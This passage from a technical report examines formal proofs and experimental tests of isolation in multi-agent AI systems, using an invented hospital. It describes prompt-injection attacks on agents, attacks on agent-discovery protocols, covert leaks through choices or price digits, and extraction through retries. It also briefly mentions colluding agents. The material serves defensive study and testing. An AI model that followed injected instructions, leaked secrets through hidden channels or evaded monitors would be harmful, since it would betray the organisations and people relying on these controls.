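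The main theorem states that every program in the language, including one that generates and runs new code, satisfies the probabilistic definition that tolerates unfinished runs. The proof uses an imaginary second version of the program:

1. Choose an observer and two runs that differ only in information hidden from that observer.
2. In the second version, skip any computation as soon as its label shows that it depends on hidden information, and return an empty value instead.
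3. This version gives the same probabilities in both runs, because it never uses the hidden information.
4. It produces each result that the observer can see at least as often as the real program does, because skipping a computation can't make the program get stuck.

The second version therefore supplies the common set of probabilities that the definition requires.

Endorsement is an explicit instruction in LLMbda, so a reviewer can find every use of it. In one example, a model sorts an untrusted email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category in order to use it as the subject line of a reply. An attacker can influence which category appears but can't write their own subject line.

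A second theorem shows that endorsing outside data can't leak secrets, because raising a value's trust label never lowers its secrecy label. At the hospital, endorsing a delivery time would not release patient data, but it would still let the email's sender affect the door, which is the purpose of the exception.

Garby and colleagues checked the theorems in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. They also used Lean to write the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs, and proved that its results have the probabilities the theory predicts. This reduces the risk that the proof describes a different system from the one the agent runs on.

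However, Lean did not check the language model or the network call that reaches it. The proof assumes that each answer comes from fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation so far. A provider that tailored answers to all of an account's past queries would break this assumption. Garby and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory treats all tools and data sources as part of the program. Someone still has to label real data correctly and put checks on the tools that need them.

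Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, was tested on 16 banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan endorsed those contents, so the theorems did not rule out the payment. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never use, so label checks contributed little to stopping those attacks.

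With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks when not under attack, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. Some of this difference may arise because Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and lets the model include endorsements in its plan. When Garby and colleagues disallowed endorsements for the other two models, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one and from 64.6% to 54.2% with the other.

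### Influence through a choice of action

A decision can carry information even when no data is copied, and FIDES's secrecy guarantee excludes this kind of influence by design. An agent could therefore reveal something about a patient's diagnosis by choosing between two approved delivery messages. Garby and colleagues warn that this kind of guarantee is weakest for agents that turn data into code, because an attacker can then leak information efficiently in this way.

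Tracking choices is also difficult. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, which labels anything done inside a branch that depends on a secret, could miss the effect of a branch that the program skips. The following hospital version of their example leaks whether a ward is open:

```
send = True
flag = True
if ward_open:
    flag = False
if flag:
    send = False
if send:
    email(supplier, "Good morning")
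```

If the ward is open, the program changes `flag` and labels it secret. It then skips the line that would change `send`, so `send` keeps its public label and the email goes out. If the ward is closed, `flag` keeps its original value and its public label, `send` becomes false, and no email goes out. The supplier learns the ward's status from whether the email arrives, even though no secret label reaches the email tool.

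LLMbda prevents the equivalent leak by stopping any program that would otherwise change a public conversation based on a secret. Stopping the program can itself reveal information, so LLMbda's guarantee has to allow for runs that don't finish.

### Building the rules into agent code

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents Elba, a system that enforces the rules using an existing programming language, Haskell. Every Haskell program has a *type* that shows what sort of result it returns and what effects it may have. A program whose type is a plain whole number, for example, can't read a file or send a message.

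A developer writes the policy as types. For the hospital's delivery notices, two functions might be enough:

```
checkOrder :: Notice -> Hospital Approved
sendNotice :: Approved -> Hospital ()
```

`checkOrder` compares a notice with the order book. It is the only function that can create an `Approved` value, and `sendNotice` accepts nothing else. The agent then works in four steps:

1. The developer's program asks for code of type `Hospital ()`, which may use only the permitted functions and calculations that have no outside effect.
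2. The language model writes the code.
3. The type checker rejects the code if it tries to send an unchecked notice or use any other outside effect, and the model tries again.
4. The system runs the code only after it passes.

The code can also start another agent with the same or tighter restrictions. Unlike CaMeL, Elba lets an agent read a result and write its next program in response.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. Their proof replaces each call to an agent with an ordinary function that asks the model for code, checks it and runs it. The proof applies only if the whole system is written in the language, including the code that handles retries. It treats the model as a source of arbitrary programs, so a hijacked model gains no extra powers. But it doesn't model the probabilities of different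 answers, so by itself it can't show that those probabilities don't depend on a secret.

Elba handles labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library with its own proofs. LIO checks labels while the program runs and blocks forbidden actions. Zhou and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulated Slack workspace, running each of 105 combinations of tasks and attacks seven times. They simulated the worst case by giving a sub-agent the attacker's text as its only instructions.

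| Model | Attacks stopped without policies | Attacks stopped with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The benchmark counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a certain web page. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found that none broke the policy. The test is useful because, with policies in place, its result doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Even without policies, all four models resisted all of the benchmark's ordinary attacks, so those attacks could not have shown whether the policies worked.

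The policies blocked many legitimate tasks. With policies on and no attack, Elba still completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. Elba took about three times as long because it calls the model more often.

### Reading a proof as an evaluator

Someone deciding whether to rely on a proof can ask the same questions of each system.

| Question | seL4 | LLMbda | Elba |
|---|---|---|---|
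| What does the proof model? | The kernel's code and a simplified version of the hardware | The language, its interpreter, and a language model whose answers depend only on the conversation | A typed language and a source of arbitrary programs |
| What can the observer see? | Stored data, but not timing | Results and conversations that the observer's label permits, but not timing | The tool calls that a program makes |
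| What exceptions does it allow? | Channels that the configuration opens | Endorsements, and leaks through runs that don't finish | Anything the developer's trusted functions permit |
| What must the deployed system match? | A verified configuration, started correctly | The labels and tool checks that the policy assumes | All agent and control code inside the language |

Whether a proof is relevant often depends on the row about the observer. The seL4 proof helps if the hospital worries that a hijacked purchasing controller could read a patient's file from memory, but none of the three proofs helps if the worry is that the controller could time replies from a shared cache.

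The exceptions can make a correct proof useless. In LLMbda, the theorems would still hold even if a programmer endorsed every email in full. Goguen and Meseguer objected for a similar reason to "trusted processes", which are components that are allowed to break the general rule. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to let these components act without limits, and wanted a precise policy for each one that an engineer could then verify. The table of permitted flows and the order-book checks form such a policy for the hospital's mediator.

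An evaluator needs a deployed system's exact version and settings to check whether a proof covers it. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified kernel, because not all its configurations have proofs. Even a system built on a verified configuration may fail to enforce isolation if its designers connect or start the components wrongly. If the hospital's supplier claims that its product has "proven isolation", the hospital should ask for the theorem, its assumptions and the settings of the machine it will receive. If an engineer later gives two partitions a shared folder, they can communicate through it even though the kernel is enforcing its policy correctly.

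### Combining parts that are secure separately

Two components can each satisfy noninterference and still leak a secret together. Suppose the records controller disguises whether a ward is open with a coin toss. Write s = 1 if the ward is open and 0 if it is closed, and k for the result of a fair coin toss, also 1 or 0. The controller publishes

a = s ⊕ k,

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ. Whatever s is, a is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so publishing a alone reveals nothing. A separate maintenance log publishes k, which doesn't depend on the ward at all. Anyone who reads both can calculate

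a ⊕ k = s.

Each part passes the probabilistic test on its own. The combined system fails because the parts share a random value, and neither proof accounts for one observer seeing that value through both parts.

Parts combine safely under stricter conditions. Suppose each part always gives the same output for the same inputs, and its public outputs depend only on its public inputs. Suppose the parts also agree on which data is secret and which is public, have no hidden connections, and never feed a secret output into a public input. Two runs that differ only in secrets then produce the same first public messages, so they also produce the same next ones, and so on. Real controllers use randomness and shared services, so an evaluator has to examine those too.

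A proved component can also fail because of the ordinary code around it. CaMeL may stop a program when a policy blocks an action, and the stop can reveal one bit about a secret. Its retry loop, which runs outside the part that tracks labels, can then restart the program. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repeated runs to extract the whole secret one bit at a time. A security definition that allows a leak from an unfinished run therefore gives little protection unless the number of runs is limited. Randori keeps its retry loop inside LLMbda and runs on simulated data before it touches the real accounts.

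Adding detail to a proved design can break the proof too. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that security properties often don't survive step-by-step development, whereas rules against specific bad behaviour usually do. For example, a design might let the mediator release the day's delivery notices in any order. A programmer could follow that design and still sort the notices differently depending on whether a certain patient is in the hospital. The design permits either order, but the order used would reveal whether the patient is there. If the design specifies the sorting rule, the programmer doesn't get to choose one.

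The seL4 project combined its security proof with a separate proof that the code matches the design, so the security result applies to the kernel as implemented (Heiser, 2026). LLMbda and Elba avoid some of the difficulty by proving a result for every program in a language. Two agents written in LLMbda and joined by more LLMbda code form one larger program, which the theorem also covers. That coverage ends where a message leaves the language, for example when one agent writes to another organisation's agent.

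In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan writes that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". Even if the hospital ran its controllers on seL4 and wrote the purchasing controller in LLMbda, it would still have to show that the mediator is the only route between the partitions, that the mediator keeps the labels on the messages it passes, and that "purchasing domain" means the same thing in both proofs. If the kernel's configuration put the order book in the purchasing partition while the LLMbda program labelled it as trusted, a hijacked purchasing controller could approve its own deliveries without contradicting either theorem.

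## Testing the separation by experiment and attack

A proof applies to a system as somebody described it, but the hospital depends on the one its engineers installed. Testing can reveal mistakes that lie outside every proof, such as an order book placed in the wrong partition. However, a test covers only the cases that someone tried. The order below starts with the tests that are cheapest and easiest to interpret:

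1. Confirm the configuration of the system that is actually running.
2. Try each forbidden flow directly.
3. Plant harmless marker data in one domain and look for it in the others.
4. Run paired trials that differ only in one domain's input.
5. Bring in attackers who know how the defence works.
6. Repeat the tests after every change of model, tool or message format.

### Configuration and forbidden flows

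Testers should read the settings from the running machines, because design documents only describe the intended setup. For each controller, they list the model version, tools, accounts, writable files and reachable network addresses. In the invented hospital, a tester logs in with the purchasing controller's account and tries to approve an order. If the approval succeeds, the mediator's check against the order book is useless.

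For the second step, testers replace the controller's language model with a short script that sends forbidden messages. A well-trained model might decline to send them, which would hide a gap in the mediator. With a script, the result depends only on the separation. The hospital's script should try at least these:

- any message from purchasing to records,
- a delivery notice with an extra field, or with a time outside the permitted hours,
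- a fire notice from the building controller, since only the alarm panel may send one,
- a direct connection from purchasing's process to the door program, bypassing the mediator.

Every attempt to break the mediator's rules should fail and leave an entry in the log. The mediator is an ordinary program, so testing each rule once and reading the code carefully gives better evidence than sending hundreds of random messages.

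*AgentRFC* (2026) describes a way to generate such attempts for the protocols that connect agents. A tool turns a protocol's written rules into a formal model and searches it for a sequence of steps that breaks a security principle. It then replays the sequence on the live software to check whether the failure occurs there. According to the paper, a property can hold for each of two protocols but fail when they share infrastructure. A hospital that connects its tools through MCP and its suppliers through A2A should therefore test with both running.

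### Marker data

A marker, often called a canary string, is an invented piece of data that appears nowhere else. The hospital could add a fictional patient, Isolde Quarrington, to the records domain and let the system do a week of ordinary work. Testers would then search the purchasing and building controllers' contexts, memories, logs and outgoing messages for her name. If they use a different name for each of the patient file, the staff questions and the backups, the name they find shows where the leak began.

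Markers can also reveal influence on the building controller. A made-up product code in a supplier's email should appear in purchasing's records but never in the building controller's context.

Searching only the system's final answers would miss many leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 1,000 scenarios. Groups of agents leaked private data in 27.2% of final outputs, compared with 43.2% for single agents, but the groups' total exposure was 68.9% when the count also included shared memory and messages between agents.

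A model can pass on a fact without the patient's name, for example by telling purchasing that "someone on ward 4 can't have quinine". The fictional patient should therefore have a few unusual details, and testers should search for those details in any wording. This search would still miss the signal that Ko and colleagues hide in the last digit of a price, or a secret that somebody deduces from several permitted answers. To test whether a secret can be deduced this way, a tester can play the contractor, ask each controller only permitted questions, and try to work out which ward the fictional patient is on.

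Markers can themselves cause contamination. The hospital should keep a list of them and remove them after the test, so that nobody orders medicine for a patient who doesn't exist.

### A paired trial

Testers can check noninterference for one change by running the same situation twice, with and without it. This paired trial can detect influence that leaves no recognisable text.

Suppose the hospital records 200 situations in which a visitor at the side door claims to work for a supplier and asks to come in. The building controller has no permission to open that door for visitors, so every opening is an error. All figures in this example are illustrative. The trial works as follows:

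1. Testers restore both controllers and everything they share to the same saved state before each run.
2. In one run, the purchasing mailbox receives an ordinary email confirming a delivery. In the other, the email has an extra sentence, which says that the supplier's staff are always in a hurry and use the side door. A random choice decides which run comes first.
3. The purchasing controller reads the email and works normally, but a test program discards the delivery notice it writes.
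4. The building controller receives a recorded notice instead, with the same wording and at the same moment in both runs.
5. Testers record whether the side door opens.

The door opens in 3 of the 200 runs with the ordinary email and in 15 of the 200 with the altered one. In this example, it never opens in both runs of a pair, so 18 pairs have different results. If the email made no difference, each of those 18 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 15, in either direction, is

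2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ = 1,976 / 262,144 ≈ 0.0075.

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 18 pairs could favour the ordinary email. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the hospital had run two separate groups of 200 without matching the situations, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.006.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The notice was identical in both runs, so the email must have influenced the building controller by an undeclared route, unless the test was faulty. The route could be a shared memory store or a delay in a shared account, but the trial doesn't show which. The altered email raised the rate of wrongful openings by an estimated 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10.

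The figure of 0.0075 is the probability of such an uneven result if the email had no effect, not the probability that no hidden route exists. A hospital that compared 50 harmless pairs of emails would have up to a 31% chance of at least one result this extreme by luck. Testers should therefore choose their comparisons beforehand and repeat any surprising result with new situations.

### Removing a link

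Testers can find the route by removing one connection at a time and repeating the trial. If the hospital gives each controller its own memory store and the altered email then causes only 3 or 4 openings, the shared store was probably the route.

In their September 2026 review, Yang and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to decide whether a failure depends on agents interacting, because an attack that succeeds in a group of agents might succeed just as well against one of them alone. The comparison has three main outcomes.

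| When testers remove the link, the failure... | What this suggests | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| persists | One controller is vulnerable by itself | A false invoice still persuades purchasing to pay |
| shrinks | The link makes the failure more likely or more harmful | A false note still affects orders but no longer affects doors |
| vanishes | The failure needs the combination | A supplier's email no longer opens the side door |

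The method doesn't suit failures that arise only when agents interact. If two controllers are colluding, removing the link between them also removes the collusion being studied. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the link in such cases and varying it, for instance by changing the rules for how the agents communicate.

Removing a channel can also change too much, because the receiving controller has less to read, may do its job differently and may fail for lack of information. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two measurements on ordinary tasks. The first removed a channel completely, and the second kept the channel but replaced its messages with uninformative filler that suited the sender's role. The second measurement isolates the effect of the messages' content, and it better predicted which channels would do the most damage if an attacker corrupted them.

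If a failure persists after testers remove a suspected route, it may have two routes, either of which is enough to cause it. For example, if the extra sentence reaches the building controller through both the memory store and a shared log, removing only one leaves the number of openings near 15. Testers who get this result should remove suspected routes in pairs before concluding that neither matters.

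### Attackers who know the defence

Human testers should receive the mediator's rules, the permitted fields and hours, and a copy of the system to practise on. A real thief might get the same information from a former employee or the company that installed the system. An attack should count as successful if the door opened or the data got out, whatever the controllers reported.

Li, Domico and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge of a defence can matter. In one test, a defender protected two channels between agents and an attacker corrupted three. Attackers who knew how the defender ranked the channels, but not which ones it had protected, succeeded 9.2% of the time because they mostly chose the same channels as the defender. Attackers who also knew the protected channels avoided them and succeeded 58.3% of the time. When the defender picked its two channels at random from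 the four most important before each run, the rates were 12.8% and 47.8%. The networks had only four to eight channels, so the attacker could corrupt a large share of each, but the test still shows that a defence can look strong until attackers learn which channels it protects.

Testers should also start from different positions, because a defence that stops every malicious email may do nothing against a hijacked controller. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) proposes injecting a malicious message at a chosen point and following its effects, averaging the results over repeated runs because agents' behaviour varies. The hospital could have testers start with an outside email, then give them control of the purchasing controller, and then of the message router.

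### What 44 evaluations leave out

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, and 16 of those also tested a defence. The researchers found four gaps.

Most of the works don't establish whether interaction between agents caused the failure. In 21 of them, the attack could also be run against a single agent, but only 6 made that comparison. In 36, at least part of the evaluation could not be run against a single agent, and only 12 of these varied the relation between the agents instead. Some works appear in both groups. A supplier who shows the hospital a high attack success rate for a group of agents may therefore have measured only how vulnerable a single model is.

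The second gap is in measurement. Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different things. Suppose a thief sends the hospital 10 emails in each of 20 campaigns, and 3 emails succeed, each in a different campaign. The attack success rate is 15% per campaign but 1.5% per email. Yang and colleagues want every rate reported with its unit and the event it counts. Of the 20 works that examined full records of each run, they found only one that reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Without such a graph, a log may show that purchasing read an email and a door opened later, but not that one led to the other.

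Third, the parts of one benchmark rarely fit another. Although 39 works compared two or more conditions, their tasks, attacks and success checks use different formats, so a hospital can't easily take an attack from one of these works and run it on its own system.

The last gap is the most serious for organisations that deal with outsiders. 42 works fixed the set of agents from the start, and the other two allowed a few new agents under a single administrator. The audit therefore offers little evidence about what happens when a new supplier's agent joins, gains trust and later has to be removed.

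### What current benchmarks test

Many well-known benchmarks measure a single agent's resistance to prompt injection, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes three of them. AgentDojo scores useful work and security together, and Agent Security Bench tests 16 types of attack against 11 defences. WASP tests agents that use websites, and attacks on them partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. WASP's designers described much of the remaining protection as "security by incompetence", because agents often failed to finish the attacker's task. A more capable model could complete those attacks, so upgrading a controller may make it less safe.

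Other benchmarks use several agents. *TAMAS*, by Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, contains 300 adversarial cases covering six types of attack in five multi-agent scenarios. *ConVerse*, by Gomaa and colleagues, tests a user's assistant against a company's agent. Neither benchmark alone shows whether a particular hospital's boundaries hold.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, come closer, because their attacks exploit the rules by which agents find and use one another. They built a system from the official A2A samples, in which a host agent passes work to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance and tried six attacks:

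| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | With a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of a genuine agent's description | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent with abilities that its description omits | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks and never supplies the input they wait for | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Makes subtasks depend on one another in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
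| Request forgery | Sends a link that makes a remote agent fetch internal data | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | Returns a document that contains code for the user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

In the card spoofing test, an agent had to pick the genuine description out of eleven, and the rate is an average over several models. The guardrail, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checked traffic between the user and the system's front end. It worked best against request forgery, perhaps because internal web addresses are easy to recognise.

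Five rates of 100% in all three domains suggest that the sample system lacked the relevant checks. A better model wouldn't necessarily help, because a remote agent's caution doesn't limit how many unfinished tasks the host holds open. In the hospital, such tasks could stop the purchasing controller from handling real deliveries, so the mediator should limit how many each sender can have open.

The evidence of success is weaker for script injection than for request forgery, though. Request forgery counted as successful when a planted marker came back from the internal address, which is direct evidence of a leak. Script injection counted as successful when a document with the marker reached the client, even though a browser might have displayed the code without running it. The official samples are also demonstrations, and Li, Chu and colleagues did not build a hardened system for comparison,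 so their results show what an unprotected system permits but not how well a mediator would work.

Li, Domico and colleagues varied where false information enters a group of agents. They corrupted one channel at a time, kept the attacker's objective the same, and recorded how often the group's final result changed from right to wrong. They used open-weight models with up to about 27 billion parameters, arranged the agents in eight networks, and gave them three kinds of work.

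In customer service, where agents decided on refunds, attacks succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents worked in a chain and about 10% when every agent could talk to every other. The most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. In debates, where every agent saw the same question, the average success rate never exceeded about 7%.

The customer-service agents were easier to mislead because each had facts that the others lacked, so a receiver could not check what it was told. Separating domains deliberately creates the same problem. The hospital's building controller can't see purchasing's email, so it can't detect when a delivery notice contradicts it. Giving the controller that email would undo the separation, so the hospital has the mediator compare each notice with an independent order book.

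Some channels are harder for attackers to reach than others. Attacks through channels inside the group did the most damage, succeeding about 70% of the time in one network, but an outsider would first have to take over an agent or intercept its messages. Attacks through channels closer to the outside succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. False information did more harm when it came from the database agent than from the customer-facing agent, because the other agents treated database reports as facts. The hospital should test false entries in a supplier's online catalogue as well as false emails.

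A detector that looked for unsupported claims on every channel prevented only 34.0% of the attacks. When it was used on only the 20% of channels that MESA ranked highest, it prevented 32.2%, and the agents got 93.3% of their ordinary tasks right, compared with 90.9% when it covered every channel. The ranking is therefore a good guide to where testers should start in a large system, but it covers only declared channels, so it would miss a shared cache or memory store that nobody had listed as one.

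| Benchmark | What it varies | Does it test isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, WASP | Attacks and defences for an agent using tools or websites | Mostly the agent's resistance |
| AgentLeak | Single agents against groups, and where testers look for leaks | Partly: it finds leaks inside the group |
| A2ASecBench | Attacks on how agents find and use one another | Yes, for the protocol's own checks |
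| MESA | The channel where false information enters | Partly: it measures the damage from permitted channels |

None of them replaces tests on the hospital's own system. For example, a system with no separation could get a perfect score on AgentDojo, as the tests of Elba without policies showed.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the hospital sends 300 hostile emails and the door never opens. The true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts is the solution of

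(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is p ≈ 0.0099. The test therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% per attempt. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean attempts.

One per cent sounds small, but email is cheap. At that rate, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as the rate. A rule that sends a supplier's messages to a member of staff after five refusals would reduce the number of attempts, at least until the attacker changed address.

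The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 different emails sent ten times each, and every repeat gave the same result, the hospital would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 9.5%.

Running more attempts doesn't show how a system handles a kind of attack that the testers left out. In the comparison described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol followed injected instructions about 17 times as often when they were close to the user's task as when they had a fixed goal. Testers who had used only fixed-goal attacks would have missed most of the danger. Similarly, testing a system with 300 English emails doesn't show whether it would follow an instruction hidden in a picture of a delivery note.

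Any change to the system makes earlier test results less relevant. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running security tests automatically whenever developers change the software. It also recommends blocking a release if results get noticeably worse, for example if a measure of failure rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. Small tests are too noisy for such a tight limit. If the true failure rate stays at 5%, the second of two 200-attempt runs will still come out more than two points worse about 15% of the time. The hospital should use more attempts or repeat a failed test before blaming the update.

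### Useful work, delay and urgent messages

A building controller that never opened any door would have an attack success rate of zero. An evaluator should therefore ask for the costs of separation as well, measured on the same configuration as the attacks. The hospital's results might look like this (all figures illustrative):

| Measure | Separation off | Separation on |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails that opened a door | 15 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
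| Genuine deliveries handled without staff | 291 of 300 | 276 of 300 |
| Typical time from email to delivery notice | 20 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Time for the slowest 1% | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| Urgent blood deliveries wrongly refused | 0 of 300 | 2 of 300 |

An extra 15 seconds hardly matters for gloves or paper. The 9-minute delays deserve more attention, because they may all fall on mornings when many lorries arrive together.

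The last row is the most worrying because, with 40 urgent blood deliveries a month, a refusal rate of 2 in 300 would block about one every four months. The true rate could be as high as 2%, by the same kind of calculation as for the attacks, and that would block almost one delivery a month. Staff need a way to open the door quickly by hand, and the test should include using it at night with the usual number of people on duty.

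Testers should send urgent messages while another domain is under attack, because task flooding can fill a queue that urgent messages also use. A test under light load wouldn't reveal this problem. The fire exits need a separate physical test with the mediator and all three controllers switched off, because the exits are supposed to work without them.

The evaluator also needs enough detail to repeat the tests. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* lists the agent's version, random seeds, fingerprints of the prompts and policies, and the list of tools. Yang and colleagues add the state of the environment and the version of the program that judged success. If a model judged success, somebody should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

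### Recovery after contamination

Stopping an attack doesn't undo what it has changed. Yang and colleagues point out that false information may survive in memories, documents, passwords and delegated permissions after staff remove its source. They describe recovery as finding everything that came from the compromise, withdrawing any authority gained through it, repairing the stored data and checking that the protected property holds again.

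The hospital can test recovery on a copy of the system with an invented false fact:

1. Plant a note in purchasing's memory that says a fictional supplier may deliver to any door.
2. Run at least 100 sessions of simulated work, so that the note has time to spread into summaries, orders and proposed changes to the supplier list.
3. Tell the response team only what they would know in a real incident, for example that a side door opened unexpectedly on Thursday.
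4. Record how long they take to find the note, how many of its copies and consequences they miss, and which services they have to stop meanwhile.
5. After the clean-up, run the paired trial again with the note's original wording in one version and a harmless note in the other, and check that any remaining difference comes only from what the testers have newly planted.

The last step needs another run with nothing planted. If the side door still opens more often in the cleaned system than in a copy that never held the note, something has survived the clean-up. Restoring a backup from before the attack may be quicker than searching for copies, but the hospital must then re-enter every genuine order placed since the backup. The test should count that work and confirm that the backup doesn't restore an old password or a delivery permission that the stores manager had withdrawn.
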